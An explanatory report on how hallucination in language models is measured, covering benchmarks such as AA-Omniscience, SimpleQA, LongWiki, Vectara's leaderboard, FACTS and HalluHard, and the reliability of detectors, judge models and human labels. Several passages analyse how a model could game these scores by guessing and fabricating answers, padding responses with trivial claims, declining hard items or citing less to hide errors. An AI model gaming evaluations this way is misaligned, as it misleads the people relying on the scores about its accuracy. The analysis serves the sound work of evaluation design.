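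In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience v1.1, a revised test with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower because of these changes, so scores on the new version are not comparable with older scores.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 follow with 48 and 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% right. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% and 11% of the answers that were not right.

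The other measures can be calculated from these figures. Fable 5.1 gets 68% of questions right and scores 46, so it is wrong on about 22%. It doesn't get the other 32% right, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. For Carbon, if c is the share of right answers, then c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, so c is about 0.59. Carbon therefore gets about 59% of all questions right and only about 5% wrong, and leaves most of the rest unanswered.

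Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Argon is even more cautious. Its hallucination rate is 4%, yet it is not among the top three by score, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right.

A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it knows few of the answers. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1%. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, which was probably most of them.

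Journalists often report hallucination rates without the correct denominator. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, whereas Artificial Analysis gives it a rate of 11%. The 4.2% may be Argon's rate. Voss also writes that a Grok model hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 at 22% in April 2026, but that was a percentage of the responses that were not correct, so the percentage of all questions must have been lower.

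Models have improved a lot in a year. On the first version of the test, in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 got 39% right with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about half of all questions. Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. Gemini got about 53% right, so it must have been wrong on about 40%. On harder questions, Carbon gets only slightly more right but is wrong far less often. Much of the recent progress at the top of the ranking has therefore come from models abstaining instead of guessing.

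Some of the change in scores comes from updates to the test rather than to the models. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several tests, including this one, and reported that better grading raised scores slightly.

### What the questions leave out

Some answer keys are wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and concluded that about 3% of the test was faulty. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Haas and colleagues found more problems and removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions that remained after other cuts, mostly because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed.

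Their figure is probably higher because, when they had to pick between similar questions for the 1,218, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. A true answer is marked wrong whenever the key is false, so this preference also made questions with false keys more likely to be chosen. After they removed the doubtful questions and accepted a range of values for numerical answers, the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. They then dropped the 73 easiest questions, which lowered the score to 55.6%.

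The choice of topics also affects the results. A third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. AA-Omniscience covers professional fields that account for 44% of American wages. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts from questions that reflect the interests of many users, but keeps only those that are hard for models and have answers in Wikipedia. Because all these tests select for difficult questions, their error rates are much higher than those in everyday use and can't be used to estimate them.

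Accuracy on hard questions is also weak evidence of reliability on easy ones. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get easy questions right every time, and the best score so far is 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). This standard is demanding because a model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 90% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. AA-Omniscience asks each question once, so it can't detect this inconsistency.

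Published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Bang and colleagues say this has happened to TruthfulQA, an older test of common misconceptions, and they generate new questions for each evaluation to avoid it. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched v1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. But the public questions were new then, so this comparison is more useful as a baseline. If scores on the public questions later rise faster than on the private ones, leakage will be a likely reason.

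These tests measure what a model can recall without looking anything up, whereas many chatbots now search the web. Every SimpleQA question came with web pages that support its answer, so a model with a search engine should find most of the questions easy. Kalai and colleagues mention that some models score nearly 100% on SimpleQA. Those models presumably used search, since the two models in the paper's own example scored less than 25%. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because if it finds nothing useful and the test grades only right or wrong, the model still scores better by making up an answer than by declining to give one.

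## Tests with long answers and supplied documents

A grader can mark a short answer right or wrong as a whole, but a biography or a page of legal advice can contain dozens of statements, most of them true and a few invented. Researchers therefore usually split long answers into individual statements and check each one. Other tests give the model a document to work from, and the grader checks whether the document supports everything in the answer.

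### One biography, six claims

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes checking individual claims as the standard way to evaluate open-ended text. In FActScore, an early method of this kind from 2023, a language model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. FActScore then searches Wikipedia for evidence on each claim and labels the claim as supported or unsupported. The score is the share of claims that are supported.

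Suppose a model writes that Virginia Woolf was an English novelist who came from London, was born in 1882, wrote *Mrs Dalloway* and won the Booker Prize in 1925. That sentence contains six claims: her nationality, her profession, her home city, her year of birth, the novel and the prize. The first five are true, but the Booker Prize was first awarded in 1969, so the score is 5/6, or 83%. The score depends partly on how the program splits the text. If it treats the prize and its date as two unsupported claims, the same biography scores 5/7, or 71%.

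A model can raise its score by writing less or by padding its answer. "Virginia Woolf was an English novelist" contains two claims, both true, and scores 100%. If the model instead keeps the invented prize but adds that Woolf was a writer, wrote in English, lived in England and published books, the score rises to 9/10, or 90%.

LongFact, a 2024 benchmark, covers topics other than biographies and checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. Its checker, SAFE, has a language model write five Google queries for each claim, reading the results of each query before writing the next, and then decide whether the claim is supported. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE receives only the short extracts on the results page. It can therefore judge a true claim unsupported because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or a false claim supported because an extract is vaguely worded.

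Some tests discourage very short answers by setting a quota of supported claims. In LongWiki, the long-answer test in HalluLens, Agnimo and colleagues use a quota of 32. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: supported claims out of all claims, and supported claims out of 32. For an answer with n claims, of which s are supported, this comes to

score = 2s/(n + 32)

as long as s is no more than 32. The two-claim sentence about Woolf now scores only 4/34, or 12%, and the original biography scores 10/38, or 26%. But the padded biography does best, with 18/42, or 43%. An extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the original biography, that is any claim with a chance above 13%, so the quota can reward guessing just as SimpleQA's F-score does.

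Recent models make few errors on the older tests. On LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI reports hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its 2025 models with web browsing. Fan and colleagues put the LongFact rate at around 1% for the GPT-5 family even without browsing, and note that the web covers the topics of such tests extensively. These rates are percentages of claims. If 1% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, about 40% of answers with 50 claims would contain at least one error.

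### Keeping to a supplied text

Checking an answer is simpler when the test supplies the evidence. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and passes them to a model with the user's question. Several benchmarks measure how closely models keep to such documents.

For RAGTruth (2024), six models summarised texts, answered questions about passages and turned structured data into prose. Human annotators then marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no support in it. Agnimo and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it contains even one marked stretch. Because RAGTruth consists of fixed responses from models such as Llama 2, it can't rank current models, but it is still useful for testing hallucination detectors.

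Vectara, a company that sells tools for RAG, ranks models by how faithfully they summarise. In late 2025 it launched a new version of its leaderboard, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, ranging from a news story about panic attacks to the manual of an electronic device. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, to infer nothing, and to make the summary no longer than 20% of the passage. A detail added from memory, such as the "2016" in the summary of the London mayoral race, would break these rules even though it is true. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts every summary below 0.5 as hallucinated.

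The resulting rate is a percentage of summaries, not claims, so longer summaries are at a disadvantage. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has about an 18% chance. Vectara therefore also publishes the average length of each model's summaries.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate. A model that would summarize 10 of 100 articles wrongly could cut its rate from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95) by declining five of those 10. To guard against this, Vectara reports how often each model answers and restricts its main chart to models that answer at least 95% of the time, but the model in this example would still qualify, with exactly 95%.

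FACTS Grounding is one of four tests in Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard*. According to The Decoder, its documents cover fields such as finance, law and medicine, and the tasks are summarizing, answering questions and rephrasing. Several judge models grade each answer. They first reject answers that don't do what the user asked, then accept the rest only if the document fully supports them. A model that avoids errors by saying almost nothing should fail this test, but could do well on Vectara's. The score is the share of answers accepted. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because some answers are rejected only for not doing what the user asked.

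Google DeepMind (2025) has published 3,513 examples from the four tests. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, holds the private questions and runs the evaluations.

### Citations checked against the full source

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to remain difficult for models that can search the web. With search, GPT-5 in its thinking mode gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, which is close to the highest possible score because some of that test's own answers are wrong. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. In one of the legal questions, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and the model has to decide whether a witness's testimony that the mechanic had talked of visiting his mother 1,000 miles away is admissible.

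A second language model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The judge, a system built around GPT-5-mini, extracts claims that have citations and searches for evidence up to five times. Unlike SAFE, it can open web pages and PDFs and read passages from their full text.

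The test checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper as evidence that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim is a hallucination.

Programming answers seldom have citations. For these, the judge reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if it installs or imports a package that doesn't exist, or calls a nonexistent function. The rates for programming are therefore percentages of responses, while the others are percentages of claims, and the published average combines the two. These are the rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search:

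| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The 84% for research includes true statements with the wrong citation, so it isn't the share of Claude's writing about research that was false. Without search, the model has to cite from memory. But the judge ignores claims without citations, so a model could leave some of its errors uncounted by citing less.

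Search prevented most of the bad references. On the research questions, the share of claims citing wrong or nonexistent sources fell from 28.1% without search to 6.4% with it for GPT-5.2, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. The content of the claims improved less, at least for GPT-5.2. The published rates imply that, among claims with a correct reference, the share unsupported by the source fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from about 74% to 24% for Claude.

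Fan and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models can't open from search results. Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often than GPT-5.2 did, and research papers less often, so its lower rate may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read. A researcher who needs the original papers might not benefit as much.

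They also suggest why models get papers' titles right more often than their contents. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its details may appear only in the paper itself. This explanation would point to missing knowledge rather than word association as the cause of the errors. It fits the mathematical argument about facts that appear once in a corpus, though Fan and colleagues didn't count how often the titles or details appeared.

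The rate was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 on law and for Claude on programming. These differences are only 2 to 3 percentage points, on at most 1,500 claims and 600 responses, so they could be due to chance, but they give no sign that search helped in either case.

In the three subjects with citations, models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. Repeated mistakes can explain only part of the rise, and the follow-up questions may also have been harder. In programming, where the follow-ups tended to narrow the task, the hallucination rate fell with each turn.

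On the legal questions, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Models that reasoned more also tended to give longer answers with more references, which Fan and colleagues think creates more opportunities for error. But the rate is a share of claims, so extra claims raise it only if they are less reliable than the others.

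Fan and colleagues graded five random claims from each response to keep models comparable. They argue that this reduces the advantage of writing fewer and less informative claims. Sampling stops a model's longest answers from dominating its score, but a random sample from a padded answer contains, on average, the same proportion of easy claims as the whole answer. HalluHard has no equivalent of LongWiki's quota.

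In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions. Some were about obscure works (artworks shown in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations), and others were about artworks and papers that don't exist. The models hallucinated more often about the obscure works than the invented ones, and declined to answer less often. The researchers think obscure names leave enough traces in the training data for a model to attempt an answer, but not enough for it to get the answer right. That would fit the experiments on familiarity features, in which a partly familiar name could stop a model from declining.

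### Does the best model stay the best?

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them, but they have scores on several of these tests:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric (correct from memory) | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| FACTS Search (correct with a search tool) | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| FACTS Grounding (acceptable answers) | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
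| HalluHard without search (hallucinated, so lower is better) | 61.9% | 64.8% with thinking, 71.8% without | 60.0% |

Claude comes last on the three FACTS tests and first on HalluHard. Gemini leads GPT-5 by more than 20 points when answering from memory, but on supplied documents they differ by only 0.6 points, which is well within the margin of error. The large gap between Claude's scores on Parametric and Search doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two tests use different questions. HalluHard is better evidence of that benefit because it tests a model with and without search on the same opening questions.

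The order changes partly because knowledge and faithfulness are different abilities. Learning more facts lets a model answer more questions from memory, but it doesn't help the model keep to a document, and might even make it more likely to add things that aren't there. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the Parametric score rose from 63.2% to 76.4% while the Grounding score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. On Vectara's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and missed the top 25. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper and less capable model, led with 3.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

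Gemini 2.5 Flash also did much worse than GPT-4.1 when answering from memory (30.7% against 51.5%) but much better on FACTS Grounding (69.9% against 45.6%). FaithJudge, another ranking from Vectara, also tests faithfulness and puts the two models in the same order as FACTS Grounding. Its judge model is given examples of hallucinations labelled by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Flash and 11.9% for GPT-4.1.

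The pattern continued with newer models in March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest ranked GPT-5.2 first on FACTS Grounding, with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Search and Parametric.

Tests of faithfulness sometimes rank the same models differently. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, evaluated 37 models in a Chinese-language context and scored factual and faithful hallucination separately. OpenAI's o3 got a perfect 100 for faithfulness, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 84. On FACTS Grounding, o3 scored 36.2% and Gemini scored 74.2%. The Hong Kong test was probably easier, since both versions of GPT-5 also scored 100. The language, the length of the documents and the rule about unhelpful answers could also have contributed, but the scores alone don't show how much each mattered.

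Abstention can also reverse the ranking of two models. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 33.2% on FACTS Parametric, far behind GPT-5. But on the original version of AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, Claude came first and GPT-5 scored below zero.

An average can also hide differences between subjects. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard was 1.9 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, almost entirely because of programming, where its rate was 25.7% and Gemini's was 31.7%. On research and medicine, their rates differed by at most 0.3 points. GPT-5 with thinking had a lower rate than either on medicine.

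A single benchmark can rank two models differently depending on whether they use search. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 with thinking had a lower average hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5 without search, but a higher one with search. On programming, Claude had the lower rate without search and GPT-5.2 had the lower rate with it.

The age of the documents probably matters too. Fan and colleagues chose research papers published no later than 2023 and medical guidelines available before 2023, so the models could have learned about them in training. On newer material, a model without search would have less to recall, and search should make a bigger difference. When the test supplies the document, a recent text may contradict what the model learned, while an old and famous one gives the model more remembered details to add. A company that wants a model to summarise this week's reports would therefore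 learn more from a test on recent documents than from any of the scores for answering from memory.

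## How well the measures agree with people and with each other

Every hallucination rate depends on a formula, a judge model or a person to decide which outputs are hallucinated, and any of these can be wrong. Researchers test these measures by comparing them with careful human labels and with each other. They use a similar method to test detectors, which predict whether an output is hallucinated without seeing the correct answer. If the labels used to grade a detector are inaccurate, a poor detector can score well.

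### Scores that count shared words

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, was designed for grading summaries. It compares the wording of a text with that of a reference text. The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has L words, the answer has m words and the reference has n, the usual score is

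ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n)

Researchers who use ROUGE to label answers often count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. One SimpleQA question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno". The wrong answer "Michio Kaku" shares one word with the reference and scores 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, so it is not counted as a hallucination. The correct answer "The IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award for 2010 was given to Michio Sugeno" scores 4/(12 + 2), or 0.29, and is counted as one because the other words in the sentence lower its score.

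*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reported that scores such as ROUGE correlate poorly with human judgments of hallucination, but many researchers kept using them to test detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much this distorted the results. Its researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from three datasets, then graded six detectors twice, first against labels from ROUGE and then against labels from a judge model, GPT-4o mini.

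Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to see which labels were better. ROUGE and the judge each caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The 40% is probably lower than usual for ROUGE, because the sample deliberately included cases where the two disagreed. Across all the answers, the judge also flagged 73% of the Llama answers that ROUGE flagged, and 63% of the Mistral ones.

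One of the six detectors uses perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote. For Mistral's answers to a set of real Google queries, this detector had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. This is a drop of 31% from the higher score, though the paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

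This was the largest drop. When the judge supplied the labels, all six detectors did worse on average for Mistral, but three of them did slightly or clearly better for Llama.

Much of the detectors' apparent success came from answer length. Every answer of more than 100 tokens scored below 0.3 on ROUGE, regardless of its content. Some detectors also respond to length. EigenScore, which compares a model's activations across several answers to the same question, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Such a detector will agree with ROUGE's labels even if neither is a good measure of truth. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers several times, the AUROC with ROUGE's labels rose from 0.852 to as much as 0.964, although this added no information.

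Length carries some information, however, because answers the judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, averaging the length of several sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, a far more elaborate detector, scored 0.77 and 0.73. One weakness of all these results is that the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector got credit for flagging "I don't know".

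### Five sets of human labels

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a wider range of measures on responses that people had already labelled. K-BertScore compares the meaning of a response with that of the source. Q² writes questions about the response and checks whether the source gives the same answers. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogues, and the consistency score from a toolkit called UniEval comes from another trained model. They also used GPT-4 as a judge and combined several measures into one. These are the scores for agreement with the human labels:

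| Measure | Average over five datasets | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Combined measure | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Q² | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Critic | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| K-BertScore | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5. The small differences between the averages mean little, because Kulkarni and colleagues used a different statistic for GPT-4 and Critic than for the other measures. The differences between datasets are more informative. Critic did well on the benchmark that resembled its training data but no better than guessing on the other. Only GPT-4 stayed well above 0.5 on every dataset.

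Some of the agreement between measures was also misleading, which is the "mirage" in the paper's full title. On two of the datasets, most responses were hallucinated, and K-BertScore and the UniEval score labelled every response as hallucinated. If 80 of 100 responses are hallucinated, a program that flags all 100 is right 80% of the time and will often agree with a good detector.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusions about models. Kulkarni and colleagues compared 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion weights. Only GPT-4's grades showed a consistent effect of size on both datasets used for this comparison. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low K-BertScores but better grades from Critic and GPT-4. These cautious models would have seemed unreliable to someone using only K-BertScore.

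### Ten answers sorted by meaning

Some detectors need no reference text and instead check whether a model gives consistent answers to the same question when it is repeated several times. The best known is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023.

In the version that Agnimo and colleagues use, the model first gives ten answers by random sampling. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then sorts them into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Ottawa" and "The capital is Ottawa" count as one answer to the question about Canada. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

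semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers. If all ten answers are in one group, its share is 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. If the answers split 5, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is

0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03

The highest possible value for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, when no two of them mean the same thing.

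The full method also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. If each of the five answers in the largest group were twice as probable as each of the others, the groups' shares would be 10/15, 3/15 and 2/15, and the entropy would fall to 0.86.

Grouping answers by meaning prevents differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty. Ten differently worded sentences that all name Ottawa have an entropy of 0, whereas comparing their exact words would count them as ten different answers.

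Semantic entropy works best when a model lacks the answer and guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday. Each date forms its own group, so the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the highest possible for three answers and a good reason to distrust all three dates.

### The same wrong answer ten times

Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are true. If a model named Toronto as the capital of Canada ten times out of ten, the entropy would be 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Any error that a model repeats consistently has this effect, and co-occurrence bias is a likely source of such errors. If a model associates a name with the subject so strongly that it nearly always gives that name instead of the right answer, sampling more answers will mostly produce the same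 name.

Wang and colleagues found that stronger association tends to make answers more consistent in GPT-5 and other models. They did not test semantic entropy, though it is generally lower when answers repeat more. Their consistency figures also appear to include correct answers, which ought to be consistent, so the results don't show how many repeated answers were wrong.

They also give a mathematical argument for why confidence fails as a warning of hallucination. In their simplified model, each example is a point with a label of +1 or −1. In some regions, 99% of the points have the same label, as when nearly everyone with a certain surname comes from the same country. In the other regions, the labels are random. A program learns to predict the labels, and a detector flags any prediction close to zero as a likely hallucination.

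Where 99% of the labels are +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. A program that has learned the pattern will predict about 0.98 for any new point there, including the one in a hundred whose label is −1. A detector with a threshold below 0.98 will miss that error, and a higher threshold would also flag all the correct predictions. In the random regions, predictions for new points are close to zero, so the detector correctly flags them.

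Wang and colleagues prove that this happens, given enough data, for a class of programs that fit their training examples exactly and still generalise well. The theorem is about a type of regression much simpler than a chatbot, although it also applies to certain very wide neural networks. It does not show how often chatbots make such errors.

### Forty-six estimators and a word count

Agnimo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such detectors in May 2026. They tested 46 estimators of a model's uncertainty on RAGTruth, where the model works from supplied documents, and on three HalluLens tasks: short questions, long answers and questions about invented things. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, because RAGTruth's human labels apply only to responses from a few older models. These are the average AUROCs for three of the estimators, and for a simple count of the tokens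 in the response:

| Detector | RAGTruth | Short questions | Long answers | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Claim-conditioned probability measures what share of the probability of possible tokens, at each point, belongs to tokens that would contradict what the model wrote. The attention score comes from the model's attention weights.

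Semantic entropy was moderately useful on short questions and worse than guessing on RAGTruth. There are two likely reasons, which the study doesn't test. First, RAGTruth labels existing responses, while semantic entropy is calculated from ten new ones, so it can measure how much a model's answers to a prompt vary but not whether a particular response contains an error. Second, the responses average about 194 tokens, and two texts that long will rarely imply each other completely, so most samples may end up in groups of their own even when they largely agree.

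On RAGTruth, no estimator had a higher average score than the number of tokens in the response. Longer responses have more room for unsupported details. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate was 27% among the shortest fifth of responses and 85% among the longest fifth. Within each fifth, length was hardly better than guessing at predicting hallucination. Some estimators remained useful within these groups, depending on the model. Claim-conditioned probability worked at every length for Mistral but fell to about chance or below for the Llama models.

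Agnimo and colleagues also ranked the estimators for each combination of model and task and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the same model on different tasks, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. A τ of 0.1 means that two rankings put 55% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Developers therefore can't choose a detector for summaries based on how well it works on trivia. For different models on the same task, τ was 0.71 on long answers and 0.66 on short questions, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on invented things.

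The three models were also very weak. Llama 2 7B gave wrong answers to 1,637 of the 1,767 short questions it attempted, so the detectors had to pick out a few right answers among many wrong ones. With a current model, wrong answers would more often be the minority, and the AUROCs could be quite different.

A reference text helps a lot when the answers are short. Given the correct answers, AlignScore, a model that checks whether one text supports another, reached 0.90 on the short questions, while the best uncertainty estimator reached about 0.75. AlignScore's best score was only 0.71 on RAGTruth, where people looked for unsupported details in long responses.

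### Judge models on disputed summaries

Judge models performed best in both *The Illusion of Progress* and the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, but they do much worse on difficult cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose articles from Vectara's leaderboard whose summaries had caused the most disagreement among five popular detectors, two of them GPT models acting as judges. People then labelled 660 summaries written by ten models.

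Bao and colleagues graded the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of other summaries that it accepts. A detector that flags every summary gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, scored only 57.7%. Vectara's own HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%.

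These scores are low partly because the articles were chosen using summaries that detectors disagreed about, and detectors that disagree can't all be right. But some detectors that weren't used to choose the articles did hardly better. Three versions of one called MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. Judges may still be useful on ordinary summaries, where the errors are often easier to see.

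The judge's prompt also makes a big difference. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested judge models on FaithBench with FaithJudge's labelled examples in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, compared with 56.3% when Bao and colleagues gave it no examples. The two studies may have used slightly different sets of summaries, but that could hardly explain a gap of 23 points. With the examples, the best judge, o3-mini, scored 84.0%, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, 60.8%.

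A majority vote among three judges scored 80.7%, only 1.2 points more than the best judge alone. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, Llama 3.3 70B 77.5% and Qwen 2.5 72B 73.2%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 86%. The judges evidently tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be.

A judge can be reliable enough to compare two methods but not to measure how often a model hallucinates. Agnimo and colleagues repeated their labelling of the HalluLens answers with a Qwen model in place of Llama 3.1 70B. The two judges largely agreed on short answers and on answers about invented things. On long answers, Qwen found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers by quality in much the same order, so the comparison of uncertainty estimators hardly changed.

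### How often people agree

Human labels are the standard for all these tests, but people disagree too. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that allows for chance, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Suppose two annotators each accept 80% of the answers and reject 20%. If they chose at random, they would both accept 64% of the answers and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they in fact agree on 90%, kappa is

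(0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, the annotators were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers. They only had to decide whether short answers were correct, and their kappa was 0.80. Most of FaithBench's 11 annotators were experts in hallucination detection, but they judged summaries, which is harder. They could label part of a summary as an unwanted hallucination, a benign one, or questionable, meaning people might reasonably disagree about it. A benign hallucination is one that the article doesn't support but that readers would accept, usually because it is true. In the summary of the London mayoral race, the date "2016" would be benign, and the nonexistent politician Zac Goldwin would be unwanted.

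Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either fully consistent or contained an unwanted hallucination. It was 0.68 when benign hallucinations counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category. The annotators reached these figures after discussing their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

Some of the disagreement was about definitions, but Bao and colleagues also found that experienced annotators overlooked hallucinations. In a 2026 study at Radboud University, readers who had passed a quiz on the text's subject still missed most of the errors in fluent text. The FaithBench annotators had a tool that highlighted the article sentences closest in meaning to the part of the summary they were checking. Annotators who label a text without such help or a second opinion probably miss many hallucinations, and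 a judge model that correctly flags the ones they missed may get a lower score as a result.

### One set of answers, several rates

FaithBench shows how far a hallucination rate can move when the outputs and the annotators stay the same and only the counting rule changes:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
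| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

These percentages come from summaries of unusually difficult articles, so they are much higher than the rates for ordinary summaries. Claude falls from fourth place among the ten models to joint seventh when benign hallucinations count, because in 21% of its summaries the worst problem was a benign addition. Such additions are a fault if the user wants only what the article contains.

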